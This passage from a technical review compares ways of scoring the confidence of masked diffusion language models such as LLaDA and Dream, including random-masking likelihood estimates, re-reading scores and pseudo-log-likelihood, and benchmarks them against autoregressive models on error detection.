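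To test this, Rojas and colleagues compared the estimates with a reference value from 1,024 random draws, repeating each estimate 16 times. The fixed points gave lower error and variance than random rates with the same number of passes, and most of the benefit came from the first two or three points. For random rates, Zhu and colleagues found that it is best to use a budget of 16 passes on 16 separate rates with one masking each, because several maskings at the same rate repeat much of the same information.

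In the imperfect example, if one pass hides one token and the other hides both, the estimate is either 0.31 or 0.35, close to the correct 0.329. If the number of hidden tokens is instead drawn at random for each pass, there is a 50% chance that both passes hide the same number, and the estimate is then 0.15 or between 0.64 and 0.81.

Fixing only the masking rate is less useful for very short texts, because the number of hidden tokens still varies. For "New York", masking tokens independently at a fixed rate of 0.5 gives an estimate with exactly the same variance as masking them at a random rate. For answers of a few words, the number of hidden tokens must be fixed.

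### Shortcuts and their biases

Reinforcement learning needs the probability of whole answers very often, because each update uses the ratio of an answer's probability under the current model to its probability under a slightly older copy. Running 128 passes for each probability would be far too slow, so researchers have looked for shortcuts.

The fastest estimate uses a single pass with the whole answer masked. Zhao and colleagues introduced it in 2025 in a method called diffu-GRPO, which also adds random noise to the prompt. Because the pass treats the tokens as independent, it gives the imperfect example 0.15 instead of 0.329. Repeating the pass does not help, because the error is systematic. Rojas and colleagues call the method severely biased.

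Estimating the log-probability from a single random masking avoids this bias, but the noise in the estimate becomes bias when the training formula applies a nonlinear function to it. For "New York", the two possible probability estimates are 1 and 0.25. Their logarithms average to the correct value, but the probabilities average to 0.625, which is too high. Zhu and colleagues prove a related result for preference training, where the average bias in the loss is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated score. They use eight passes per estimate and apply the same maskings to the current and reference models, so much of the noise cancels when they subtract one estimate from the other. A confidence score for one answer under one model involves no such subtraction, so its noise doesn't cancel this way.

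Rojas and colleagues credit Gong and colleagues with improving on the single masked pass by using two complementary maskings, where the second hides exactly the tokens that the first left visible. Each token is then predicted once while hidden, and most predictions are made with some of the answer visible. However, the sum of these log-probabilities is still biased. A token is more likely to be hidden in the more heavily masked of the two copies, so difficult predictions count for more than they do in the ELBO. If the first masking rate is uniformly random and the second is 1 minus the first, the average for "New York" corresponds to a probability of about 0.40 instead of 0.5.

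Pseudo-log-likelihood masks one token at a time, leaves the rest visible, and adds up the $L$ log-probabilities. Exponentiating the sum gives 1 for "New York" and $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ for the imperfect example, both of which are too high. The method uses only the easy end of the curve whose area is the ELBO, while the fully masked pass uses only the hard end.

A poor estimate of probability may still rank completions well. Samuel and Charpentier tested small language models on nine sets of tasks in which the model must give the correct completion the highest score. A variant of pseudo-log-likelihood was more accurate than random masking and more than ten times faster.

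In reinforcement learning, the better estimate of the ELBO did pay off. Rojas and colleagues compared their method, which uses three fixed masking rates, with diffu-GRPO on LLaDA. Both models first went through the same kind of supervised training. With 256 tokens per answer, the accuracies in percent were:

| Benchmark | LLaDA before training | diffu-GRPO | Three fixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 76.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
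| MATH500 | 32.4 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| Countdown | 19.5 | 32.0 | 74.2 |
| Sudoku | 6.7 | 16.7 | 26.4 |

The two methods use different estimates, but they also differ in that diffu-GRPO works with separate tokens and the other method with whole answers. To isolate the effect of the estimate, Rojas and colleagues also trained four models on Countdown, changing only how they estimated the ELBO. More accurate estimates led to larger improvements, and three fixed rates beat random sampling even when random sampling used more passes.

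Training with the biased single-pass estimate still improved LLaDA on all four benchmarks, plausibly because training uses a ratio of two probabilities for the same answer, so a bias that affects both about equally mostly cancels out. The bias matters more for a confidence score because it differs between answers. A fully masked pass underestimates the probability of an answer more when its words depend strongly on each other, as in a full name, than when they depend on each other less.

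### How well it separates right from wrong

Researchers already use the random-masking likelihood to choose between given answers on benchmarks such as MMLU and HellaSwag. The software scores every option and picks the one with the highest likelihood. *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) still uses this method for its pre-trained models, but its instruction-tuned models generate their answers.

The likelihood can be unreliable even here. *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration* (2026) scored answer options by their likelihood under the instruction-tuned version of LLaDA, using 32 draws. The highest-scoring option was correct for 47.8% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a school science test, and for 28.6% in GPQA, where guessing would give about 25%. Nie and colleagues measured an accuracy of 88.5% on ARC-Challenge when the same model wrote its answers. The two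 set-ups probably differ in other ways too, such as whether the prompt lists the options. Still, the model could evidently answer many questions for which a wrong option had the highest likelihood.

Detecting errors is a different task, because one has to compare answers to different questions. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested the likelihood for this in the comparison described in the previous section, both as a total and divided by the number of tokens. The PRRs for two of the models were:

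| Dataset | LLaDA-1.5, total | LLaDA-1.5, per token | Dream, total | Dream, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| SamSum | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.31 |
| WMT14 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| WMT19 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.46 |
| CoQA | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| TriviaQA | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| MMLU | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| GSM8K | 0.23 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
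| Mean | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

On average, the total works better for LLaDA-1.5 and the per-token value for Dream. The two are about equal for ReFusion, at 0.16 and 0.15.

The effect of dividing by length also depends on the task, which the averages don't show. On CoQA, TriviaQA and GSM8K, it made the score worse for all three models. On translation and on the chat summaries in SamSum, it helped Dream and ReFusion and hurt LLaDA-1.5. This is probably because an answer's length helps predict whether it is correct in question answering. If a model rambles in reply to a short factual question, or needs an unusually long solution for a school maths problem, the answer is more likely to be wrong, and the total likelihood penalises the extra length. The length of a translation mostly depends on the length of the original, so penalising it makes less sense. This doesn't explain why the total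 also worked better for LLaDA-1.5 on translation.

The MMLU row doesn't really test random masking, because the answers have one token and Vazhentsev and colleagues say that they did no masking there. On all three models, the result is close to the final-step sequence probability's: 0.35 against 0.34 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.75 against 0.71 on Dream, and −0.06 against −0.09 on ReFusion. Without MMLU, the better version of the likelihood has a mean PRR of 0.25 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.30 on Dream and 0.20 on ReFusion. The commit-time score needs no extra passes and has higher means of 0.31, 0.36 and 0.27.

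The score with the clearest link to the probability of the text is therefore worse at finding errors than the commit-time score, which is recorded during writing and needs no extra computation. The main cause is more likely to be random masking than noise, since going from 16 to 128 draws usually made no difference. Random masking scores the model on many predictions that it never made while writing, whereas the commit-time score uses the predictions that produced the answer. For example, random masking may hide the start of an answer and show the end, although LLaDA writes mostly from left to right.

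With Dream, the per-token likelihood beats the commit-time score on both summarization datasets (0.22 against 0.11 on XSum and 0.31 against 0.03 on SamSum), where most scores that take little compute do badly.

### As a part of sampling-based methods

Some methods sample several answers and combine their agreement with their probabilities. For masked diffusion models, these methods normally take the probabilities from the final denoising step, which makes them unreliable. Vazhentsev and colleagues replaced them with the random-masking likelihood and conclude that this improves every method on every dataset. Their results mostly agree, but not entirely. These are the mean PRRs before and after the change:

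| Method | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream | ReFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence entropy | 0.12 → 0.25 | 0.29 → 0.08 | −0.10 → 0.16 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.19 → 0.27 | 0.26 → 0.15 | 0.12 → 0.28 |
| Semantic density | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.31 → 0.40 | 0.14 → 0.19 |
| CoCoA | 0.21 → 0.38 | 0.32 → 0.43 | 0.34 → 0.36 |

Sequence entropy averages the negative log-probability per token over the sampled answers. Semantic density estimates how much probability falls on answers close in meaning to the given one. CoCoA multiplies the given answer's uncertainty by its average dissimilarity to the sampled answers.

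Nine of the twelve averages rise, one stays the same, and two fall, both on Dream. Semantic entropy's score on that model drops from 0.58 to 0.29 on TriviaQA and from 0.21 to −0.06 on translation from German. Dream's total likelihood is nearly useless for translation by itself, which may explain part of the decline. But it does well on TriviaQA, so the drop there must have another cause, possibly noise. Semantic entropy adds up the probabilities of answers with the same meaning, so one estimate that is far too high can dominate a group. Even on LLaDA-1.5, where the average rises, semantic entropy's score falls from 0.42 to 0.09 on MMLU.

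CoCoA benefits most reliably, and the better form of the likelihood again depends on the model. Dividing by length raises CoCoA's mean from 0.43 to 0.53 on Dream, the best result of any method on that model, but lowers it from 0.38 to 0.34 on LLaDA-1.5. It makes little difference on ReFusion (0.36 and 0.37).

Much of CoCoA's performance comes from comparing samples. Kernel language entropy, which measures only how much the sampled answers differ in meaning, reaches 0.36 on LLaDA-1.5, 0.47 on Dream and 0.39 on ReFusion without using any probabilities. The best version of CoCoA with the random-masking likelihood scores 0.02 higher on LLaDA-1.5, 0.06 higher on Dream and 0.02 lower on ReFusion. On ReFusion, CoCoA did better with the entropy from the final step (0.40) than with either form of the likelihood. Adding the likelihood therefore gives a modest gain at best for someone who already generates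 several samples.

### Exact and tighter figures

Several methods give an exact probability or a tighter bound, but Vazhentsev and colleagues included none of them in their comparison, so the evidence on whether these methods would detect errors better is indirect.

The simplest method is to score the text in a fixed order, from left to right. The scorer masks the whole answer, records the probability of the true first token, reveals that token, records the probability of the second, and so on. The product of these probabilities is the exact probability that the model would generate this text if it sampled one token at a time in that order. For the imperfect example, it is 0.40. This method adds no random noise, but it takes one pass per token, so a 200-token answer needs 200 passes and diffusion's speed advantage is lost. The result is also the probability under a decoder that the user probably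 did not use. The mismatch may be small for LLaDA, which generates text mostly from left to right, and larger for Dream.

Any other order works the same way, including the confidence order that Turok and colleagues used. If the model generated the answer one token per step and never re-masked, the product of its commit-time probabilities is already the exact score for the order it followed, so no extra passes are needed. The results for the commit-time score are therefore the closest available evidence on how well exact single-order scores would detect errors, but they are only a rough guide because the answers in that test came from parallel decoding.

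A model that has also learned to predict the next token can score a text from left to right in a single pass, as an autoregressive model does, instead of using one pass per token. Samuel and Charpentier trained networks that can do this by using both losses. A model needs suitable training from the start or in an additional round. The resulting score is the text's probability under left-to-right generation, but an answer that the model wrote by filling in masks comes from a different distribution. Samuel and Charpentier tested these scores on choosing between given completions, using models with 470 million parameters, but not on finding errors in the models' own answers.

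Block diffusion models, which use diffusion only inside each block, are a compromise. The chain rule applies exactly between blocks, and each block has its own ELBO:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{b} \log p(y^{b} \mid y^{<b}, x) \;\ge\; \sum_{b} B(y^{b} \mid y^{<b}, x),$$

where $y^b$ is block $b$, $y^{<b}$ stands for the blocks before it, and $B$ is the ELBO of one block. Disagreement between orders can loosen the bound only inside a block. With blocks of one token the bound is exact, and with blocks of about four tokens one can still compute the exact sum over all orders, as Scheufele and colleagues showed. Arriola and colleagues introduced the block-wise estimate in 2025, and *LLaDA MoE v2* uses it to score SDAR, a model that writes in blocks, on multiple-choice benchmarks.

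With the block-wise bound, the model predicts each block without using later ones. That is a disadvantage for filling gaps in an existing document, but it matches how these models write. LLaDA also writes long answers in blocks, but the ordinary random-masking estimate often leaves text in later blocks unmasked while the model predicts earlier ones. Keeping the later blocks masked would bring the estimate closer to how LLaDA writes, but it would require separate passes for each block.

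The last option is a network designed to handle every order. LLaDA's loss covers every order, but its network lets each position attend to all the others, so changing which tokens are visible requires a new pass. If each position instead attends only to those earlier in a chosen order, a single pass gives all the factors for that order. The predictions lose some of the flexibility of bidirectional attention, and the result is exact only for the chosen order. Averaging the log-probabilities of a few random orders again estimates the ELBO, but each pass covers every masking level from fully hidden to a single missing token, which removes the largest source of noise in the random-masking estimate.

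## Scoring tokens the model can already see

Random masking needs many passes because each one hides different tokens. The re-reading score hides nothing and needs one pass. The software feeds the finished text back to the model with every token visible, and reads off the probability that the model gives to each token at its own position. If $X = (x_1, \dots, x_N)$ is the prompt followed by the answer, and $U$ is the set of positions one wants to score, then

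$$\text{re-reading score} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{i \in U} \log p_i(x_i \mid X).$$

Zhong, Wu and colleagues proposed this for masked diffusion models in *Efficient Self-Evaluation for Diffusion Language Models via Sequence Regeneration*, under the name DiSE.

Taken literally, the score of a visible token is its probability given a text that already contains it, which should be 1. In the two-city language, re-reading gives both "New York" and "Los Angeles" a probability of 1. These can't be probabilities of texts, because they add up to 2. Training ignores the output at visible positions, so a network can copy its input there, and a network that does so would give a probability of 1 even to a string of random words. The score is useful only if the network copies imperfectly and fails more often on wrong tokens.

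### Why the network does not simply copy

The same question came up earlier for BERT-style models. In *Unmasking the Mask*, Kaneko and Bollegala (2021) measured social bias by comparing a model's scores for stereotyped sentences and their counterparts, using the average log-probability of the visible tokens as the score. They argue that the probabilities stay below 1 because the network predicts each token from a compressed representation of the sentence, which loses some information. With the whole sentence visible, BERT's top prediction matched the token at 83% of the tested positions. RoBERTa, a later model of the same kind, reached 99.5%. When the researchers shuffled the tokens, these figures fell to 70% and 81%, even though every token was still visible.

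Unlike LLaDA, however, BERT is also trained to make predictions at positions that are not masked. Of the tokens it learns to predict, 10% are left unchanged and another 10% are replaced with random words.

Zhong and colleagues tested how a masked diffusion model treats a visible token that doesn't belong. They replaced one token of a complete sentence with a random one and checked where the original ranked in the model's prediction for that position. In 20,000 trials, the original was among the top five 88.85% of the time and among the top ten 96.14%. Their explanation is that training teaches the network to use the surrounding text to get from a mask to the right word, and that much the same computation still works when it starts from another token.

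They also compared the distributions the model predicted for a position when it held the correct token, a mask or a random token, in 2,509 cases. On average, the distribution with the mask was much closer to the one with the correct token than to the one with the random token. When a visible token fits its context, the model's prediction is therefore fairly similar to the one it would make if the token were hidden.

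The ranking test shows that context influences the prediction, but the re-reading score depends on how much probability the model gives the wrong token. Suppose the model gives a wrong visible word a probability of 0.90 and the original word 0.04. The original ranks second, so the trial counts as a success, but the re-reading score barely reflects the error.

In *Corrective Diffusion Language Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) changed one operator, name or number in working programs, kept the cases where the program then failed its tests, and read the probability of every visible token in a single pass. The base version of LLaDA gave correct tokens 0.235 more probability on average than the error. The error had the lowest probability in the function only 17.8% of the time, but it was among the lowest five 77.0% of the time. Dream had a much larger average gap, 0.578, but was worse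 at locating the error, which ranked lowest 9.4% of the time and among the lowest five 59.0% of the time. The probabilities give some indication of where the error is, but many correct tokens score as low as the wrong one.

Researchers disagree about how well such probabilities show which tokens to re-mask. *Guided Star-Shaped Masked Diffusion* (2025) calls this kind of error detection unreliable in practice, because training never ties the probabilities at visible positions to correctness. *Training-Free Self-Correction for Multimodal Masked Diffusion Models* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports more success with an image-generation model. Averaged over 2,000 samples, the model gave altered image tokens clearly lower probabilities than the original ones. Re-masking the low-probability tokens raised its score on GenEval, an image benchmark, from 0.86 to 0.90. However, the Dream result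 is a reason not to infer too much from an average gap, and a wrong image token may be easier to spot than a wrong number in an argument.

Averaging over a long answer weakens the signal further. If each correct token has probability 0.98 and a single wrong one has 0.75, the error lowers the mean log-probability by only 0.003 over a 100-token answer, compared with 0.027 over a ten-token stretch that contains it.

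### What hiding each token changes

The obvious alternative is the pseudo-log-likelihood from the previous section, which hides each token before asking for its probability:

$$\text{PLL}(X) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i(x_i \mid X \text{ with } x_i \text{ masked}).$$

Each term is now a real conditional probability, the probability of a token given all the others. Training covers this prediction, but rarely, because with a uniformly random masking rate only about one draw in 200 hides exactly one token of a 200-token answer. The drawback is that scoring takes one pass per token.

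In *Masked Language Model Scoring*, Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) used the pseudo-log-likelihood from BERT-style models to help choose among a speech recogniser's 100 best transcripts. The large version of RoBERTa reduced the word error rate from 7.26% to 5.05%, compared with 5.30% using the ordinary sequence probability from a GPT-2 model of similar size. They also trained a copy of BERT to predict the total pseudo-log-likelihood from the unmasked sentence in one pass. PRISM, a method for masked diffusion models, does something similar for each token. According to *NAVIRA* (2026), it adds an output to the network and trains it to estimate how probable each token would be if it were hidden. DiSE needs no extra training, but it is limited to the network's existing outputs.

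Hiding one token at a time still doesn't produce a probability of the text, because the model can use the surrounding tokens to guess the hidden one. For example, it can guess either word of "New York" from the other. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found the same problem inside single words. Rare words usually consist of several tokens, each easy to guess from the rest, so they get inflated scores. To correct this, Kauf and Ivanova also hide the tokens that come later in the word when scoring each token.

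In *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026) tried to find typing errors in a prompt by hiding each token in turn, but even corrupted tokens such as "teh" got probabilities near 1. They attribute this to the otherwise clean context. The inflation that Kauf and Ivanova describe could also have contributed, since misspelt words tend to split into several tokens. Re-reading is unlikely to do better because it leaves every part of the word visible.

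Kaneko and Bollegala object to hiding tokens, partly because it removes information about the word and partly because the context then changes from one prediction to the next. For a confidence score, though, removing that information makes the prediction a test. They also argue that when several words would fit a blank position, each gets a low probability, and this objection does apply to confidence scores. In "It flows into the Black Sea", a hidden "flows" shares probability with "drains" and "empties", so its score drops although nothing is wrong. When "flows" is visible, the model can see which of the acceptable words the text uses. Scoring visible tokens could therefore penalise free choices of wording less, which would be an advantage.

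### Finding wrong answers

For the main test, Zhong and colleagues had LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5 write five answers to each question and measured how well the score separated the right answers from the wrong ones. The tasks were Countdown, GSM8K, MATH500 and SVAMP, a set of simple word problems with varied phrasing. The output length was set to 128, 256 or 512 tokens, and the models wrote in blocks of 32, committing two tokens per step. The score covered only the last ten tokens before the padding, where the final answer usually appears.

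Averaged over the twelve combinations of task and length, LLaDA's AUROC was 0.637 with re-reading, 0.573 with 32 draws of random masking and 0.532 with one draw. For LLaDA-1.5, the figures were 0.592, 0.567 and 0.535. Re-reading therefore did better with one pass than random masking did with 32, although all of these scores are weak.

The comparison is uneven, because random masking scored the whole answer and re-reading only the end of it. An additional test with the re-reading score averaged over all tokens allows a fairer one. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three lengths:

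| Model and task | Random masking, 32 draws | Re-reading, all tokens | Re-reading, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Countdown | 0.562 | 0.662 | 0.574 |
| LLaDA, GSM8K | 0.579 | 0.581 | 0.645 |
| LLaDA, MATH500 | 0.546 | 0.529 | 0.616 |
| LLaDA, SVAMP | 0.605 | 0.595 | 0.712 |
| LLaDA-1.5, Countdown | 0.562 | 0.645 | 0.556 |
| LLaDA-1.5, GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.569 | 0.613 |
| LLaDA-1.5, MATH500 | 0.559 | 0.537 | 0.564 |
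| LLaDA-1.5, SVAMP | 0.565 | 0.585 | 0.635 |

When it scores all tokens, re-reading averages 0.592 for LLaDA and 0.584 for LLaDA-1.5, about 0.02 above random masking. Without Countdown, it falls slightly behind random masking on both models. Most of DiSE's advantage on the other three tasks therefore comes from scoring only the end of the answer, and random masking might also improve if it scored only those tokens. Re-reading still roughly matches random masking while using one pass instead of 32.

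The pattern is reversed on Countdown, where scoring the full text works better than scoring only the last ten tokens. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, so the answer is a whole equation. The last ten tokens may contain only part of it, which would explain the difference. Scoring the whole final block, including padding, made the results worse.

The score can also be used to choose among the five answers. Picking the answer with the highest score over its last ten tokens raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 52.2% to 57.4%, while 32 draws of random masking raised it to 54.8%. For LLaDA-1.5, the same score raised accuracy from 53.4% to 56.6%, and random masking raised it to 55.6%. Scoring all tokens also beat random masking here, with 56.2% for LLaDA and 56.4% for LLaDA-1.5.

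Zhong and colleagues also use the score to adjust the length of an answer. Their method masks the last 20 tokens, adds one more blank, has the model fill them in again, and keeps the longer version if its score is higher. It masks one more token in each round and stops after four rounds without improvement or after trying ten versions. This raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 52.2% to 53.8% but took 44% more forward passes. Giving the model ten more positions from the start raised accuracy to only 52.4%.

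Yadav and colleagues tested a close relative of the re-reading score in a different setting, with 200 questions per task and one answer to each. Their score also comes from one pass over the finished text, but takes the highest probability at each position instead of the probability of the token that is there. The two agree wherever the model's top prediction is the visible token. The AUROCs were:

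| Task | LLaDA | Dream |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.617 | 0.707 |
| GSM8K | 0.681 | 0.516 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.772 | 0.745 |

On ARC-Challenge, the prompt asked for only the letter of the correct option, so the score depended almost entirely on one visible letter, yet it still did better than on the longer answers. The average scores were between 0.976 and 1.000, so the ranking depended on very small differences. Li and colleagues got a much higher AUROC on GSM8K, 0.826, using nearly the same score.

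### Multiple choice by re-reading the question

On multiple-choice tests, Zhong and colleagues scored every option and counted how often the highest-scoring one was correct. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, random masking (32 draws) | ARC-Challenge, re-reading | GPQA, random masking (32 draws) | GPQA, re-reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 47.8 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 30.1 |
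| LLaDA-1.5 | 48.8 | 56.7 | 27.5 | 29.9 |
| Dream | 31.6 | 47.2 | 25.9 | 29.7 |

The improvement on ARC-Challenge is clear, but the differences on GPQA are hard to tell from noise because GPQA has only 448 questions, which gives each figure a standard error of about two points.

The re-reading score for ARC-Challenge covers only the last two tokens of the prompt and none of the answer. Because the network attends in both directions, an option placed after the question changes the probabilities that the model gives to the question's tokens, and the score measures how well the end of the question fits that option. An autoregressive model can't be scored this way, because its probabilities for the prompt don't depend on what follows. For GPQA, the score covers the last seven tokens of the prompt and the first two of the answer.

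This may be a sensible way to choose an option, but the ARC-Challenge result isn't evidence for using the probabilities of the answer's own tokens. The chosen tokens also differ between benchmarks, and Zhong and colleagues leave a systematic way of choosing them to future work. Someone with a new task would first have to find a good choice using questions with known answers.

### Mistakes that fit their surroundings

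The evidence comes from few models, and the two main ones, LLaDA and LLaDA-1.5, are closely related because LLaDA-1.5 is LLaDA after preference training. On Dream, with the same four tasks and two lengths, re-reading averaged an AUROC of 0.544, against 0.506 for random masking, and fell below 0.5 in two of the eight settings. Zhong and colleagues did not test models that combine diffusion with autoregressive generation, such as those trained to write block by block, and they expect differences in training and design could change the results. They also did not compare re-reading with a commit-time score, which is the natural baseline because it needs no extra pass.

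A more basic reason to expect modest results is that a model's own mistakes usually fit their context, unlike random or planted errors. Suppose a solution works out 6 × 7 as 48 and carries 48 through to the final line. When the model scores the finished text, the last ten tokens agree with everything before them, so the score is high. A commit-time score could reflect the model's uncertainty when it first wrote 48. Yadav and colleagues cite a suggestion by Li and colleagues that diffusion confidence measures how consistent an answer is with itself rather than whether it is correct.

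Extra training can make the probabilities at visible positions more informative. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaDA for 2,000 more steps on texts in which a tenth of the visible tokens had been replaced with random ones, adding a loss for predicting the originals. On HumanEval programs with one planted error, the error then had the lowest probability 60.8% of the time, up from 16.5%. After the same amount of ordinary masked training, the figure was 15.2%. With the new training, wrong tokens had an average probability of 0.19, compared with 0.97 for correct ones. The model's top prediction at the wrong positions still had an average probability of 0.87, because the model was confident about which token belonged there. A score based on the top prediction, like the one Yadav and colleagues used, would therefore miss most of the improvement.

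None of the versions could repair the models' own incorrect programs, which differed from the reference solution by a median of 59 tokens. Zhang and colleagues point out that this failure is weak evidence of whether the models had noticed the errors. But these are the mistakes a confidence score has to detect, and the success with single planted errors may not carry over to them.

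## Ranking right and wrong answers: diffusion against autoregressive models

Whether masked diffusion models rank their answers better or worse than autoregressive ones depends on what a paper means by an autoregressive baseline. Papers use the phrase for three different experiments:

| Experiment | Who writes the answers | Where the score comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowed method | A diffusion model | The same diffusion model, with a method designed for autoregressive models |
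| Autoregressive judge | A diffusion model | A separate autoregressive model that reads the finished text |
| Own text | Each model | Its own probabilities |

Only the own-text experiment shows which kind of model gives the better warning of its own mistakes.

Vazhentsev and colleagues mostly test confidence methods borrowed from autoregressive models on diffusion models. They label scores such as final-step sequence probability and semantic entropy "AR baselines", but no autoregressive model writes or scores the answers in those tests. The low PRRs of the final-step scores therefore show that the method transfers badly to diffusion, but they don't measure how well LLaMA or Qwen would rank its own answers to the same questions. Some of these methods assume that text is written left to right. RAUQ, for example, combines each token's probability with its attention to the token just before it,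 which a diffusion model may have written later.

### An autoregressive model as judge

Zhong and colleagues scored LLaDA's answers to mathematics problems by their perplexity under LLaMA-3-8B. AUROC averaged 0.578, compared with 0.637 when LLaDA re-evaluated the last ten tokens of its own answers. For answers from LLaDA-1.5, the averages were 0.572 and 0.592, respectively.

Most of LLaMA's deficit comes from the number puzzles in Countdown, where its perplexity did worse than guessing, with an average AUROC of 0.46 on LLaDA's answers and 0.47 on LLaDA-1.5's. Without Countdown, the averages look different:

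| Answers from | LLaMA perplexity | Re-reading, last ten tokens | Re-reading, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.616 | 0.658 | 0.568 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.605 | 0.604 | 0.564 |

On ordinary mathematics problems, a left-to-right model ranked the diffusion model's answers better than the diffusion model did when it rescored all of its own tokens. When the diffusion models rescored only the end of each answer, LLaDA outperformed the left-to-right model and LLaDA-1.5 tied with it.

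The results are similar when the task is to choose the best of five answers. Selecting by LLaMA's perplexity raised LLaDA's average accuracy from 52.2% to 54.5% and LLaDA-1.5's from 53.4% to 55.2%, less than re-reading did. On Countdown with 512 positions, it lowered accuracy from 12.5% to 11.3% for LLaDA and from 17.2% to 13.3% for LLaDA-1.5. With Countdown excluded, LLaMA's choices for LLaDA-1.5 were right 67.5% of the time, compared with 66.9% for re-reading.

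The two models also did about equally well on multiple-choice options that neither had written. LLaMA gave the correct option the highest probability on 53.0% of the ARC-Challenge questions and 30.4% of the GPQA questions. LLaDA's re-reading score was highest for the correct option on 54.2% and 30.1%, respectively.

A weaker judge is much less useful. In Vazhentsev and colleagues' tests, the perplexity of LLaDA-1.5's answers under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, had a mean PRR of only 0.05, and its ranking was worse than random on three of the eight datasets. Perplexity correlated moderately with quality only for translation (−0.31 from French and −0.36 from German), where quality depends largely on fluency. LLaMA-3-8B can solve many of the mathematics problems itself, which probably explains much of its advantage as a judge, although the two judges were tested on different tasks and with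 different measures.

A judge's score therefore depends on what the judge learned in training as well as on the text. Using a judge also requires loading a second model, and a user who has an autoregressive model good enough to judge answers might prefer to ask it the question directly.

### Each model on its own answers

In the own-text experiment, Li and colleagues gave the same questions to the instruction-tuned versions of LLaDA, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with matched prompts and greedy decoding. The models reasoned step by step on the mathematics problems, with a limit of 512 tokens (256 on SVAMP, where solutions are shorter). They answered TriviaQA questions directly, with a limit of 64 tokens.

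The confidence score is the plain average of the token probabilities. For Qwen and Llama these are the usual next-token probabilities. For LLaDA this is the re-reading score with probabilities in place of their logarithms. The AUROCs, with accuracy in brackets, were:

| Benchmark | LLaDA | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.826 (62.9%) | 0.611 (79.8%) | 0.737 (82.2%) |
| MATH-500 | 0.836 (15.6%) | 0.549 (46.8%) | 0.576 (56.8%) |
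| SVAMP | 0.680 (86.2%) | 0.560 (83.1%) | 0.790 (84.3%) |
| GSM-Hard | 0.690 (24.8%) | 0.671 (52.4%) | 0.691 (32.1%) |
| TriviaQA | 0.533 (43.4%) | 0.850 (57.8%) | 0.839 (73.5%) |

LLaDA's lead of 0.215 over Qwen on GSM8K is too large to be explained by the choice of problems. When Li and colleagues resampled the problems 2,000 times, the 95% interval for the lead was 0.170 to 0.259. On average, LLaDA's right answers scored 9.7 percentage points higher than its wrong ones, compared with 1.3 points for Qwen. The MATH-500 result is less precise because LLaDA solved only 78 of the 500 problems.

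But the size of LLaDA's lead depends heavily on which autoregressive model it is compared with. Against Llama, the lead shrinks to 0.089 on GSM8K and disappears on GSM-Hard, and LLaDA trails by 0.11 on SVAMP. The two autoregressive models differ by 0.23 on SVAMP, more than LLaDA and Qwen differ on GSM8K. Li and colleagues call Qwen the matched baseline, but LLaDA shares no weights with it, and Llama is at least as natural a comparison. Across the four mathematics benchmarks, LLaDA averages 0.758, Llama 0.699 and Qwen 0.598. Adding TriviaQA puts Llama slightly ahead of LLaDA, at 0.727 against 0.713.

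How the score combines token probabilities also matters. On GSM8K, replacing Qwen's average with the lowest probability of any token raised AUROC from 0.611 to 0.663. On a subsample of LLaDA's answers, the same change lowered it from about 0.855 to 0.72. Plain averaging suits LLaDA better than Qwen, but this accounts for only part of the gap between them. Using only Qwen's last eight tokens lowered AUROC to about 0.49, roughly chance. By that point the reasoning has usually produced the result, and the final tokens only repeat it.

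Length could produce a spurious advantage if long answers were both less accurate and less confident. To check this, Li and colleagues sorted each model's GSM8K answers into three groups by length:

| Length of answer | LLaDA | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest third | 0.852 | 0.665 |
| Middle third | 0.762 | 0.647 |
| Longest third | 0.811 | 0.585 |

LLaDA stays ahead in every group, so length does not explain its lead.

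Three other models from the LLaDA family scored between 0.798 and 0.839 on a set of 200 GSM8K problems. It is less clear that the result extends to other diffusion models. Dream reached only 0.516 on GSM8K in the test by Yadav and colleagues described in the previous section, which used a closely related score.

### Better ranking, more mistakes

A user who can discard doubtful answers cares about the error rate among the rest. That rate depends on how well confidence ranks the answers and on how often the model is right. Li and colleagues measured it with a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among the most confident answers as the share kept grows. The area under the curve is the average error rate over all shares, so a smaller area is better.

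On GSM8K the area was 0.144 for Qwen and 0.176 for LLaDA. Qwen wins despite its poor ranking because it starts with far fewer errors. To separate the two effects, one can compare each area with the best and worst that the model's accuracy allows. If a share $e$ of the answers is wrong, random order gives an area of $e$ and perfect order gives

$$e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

| Model | Random order | Actual | Perfect order |
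|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 0.371 | 0.176 | 0.079 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.202 | 0.144 | 0.022 |

LLaDA's score achieves about 67% of the possible improvement over random order, and Qwen's achieves about 32%. This measure is PRR without the cut-off at half the answers. Although LLaDA's ranking is about twice as good on this measure, a LLaDA user still ends up with more mistakes on average than a Qwen user. LLaDA was also slower in this set-up, taking 7.97 seconds per problem compared with 6.35 for Qwen.

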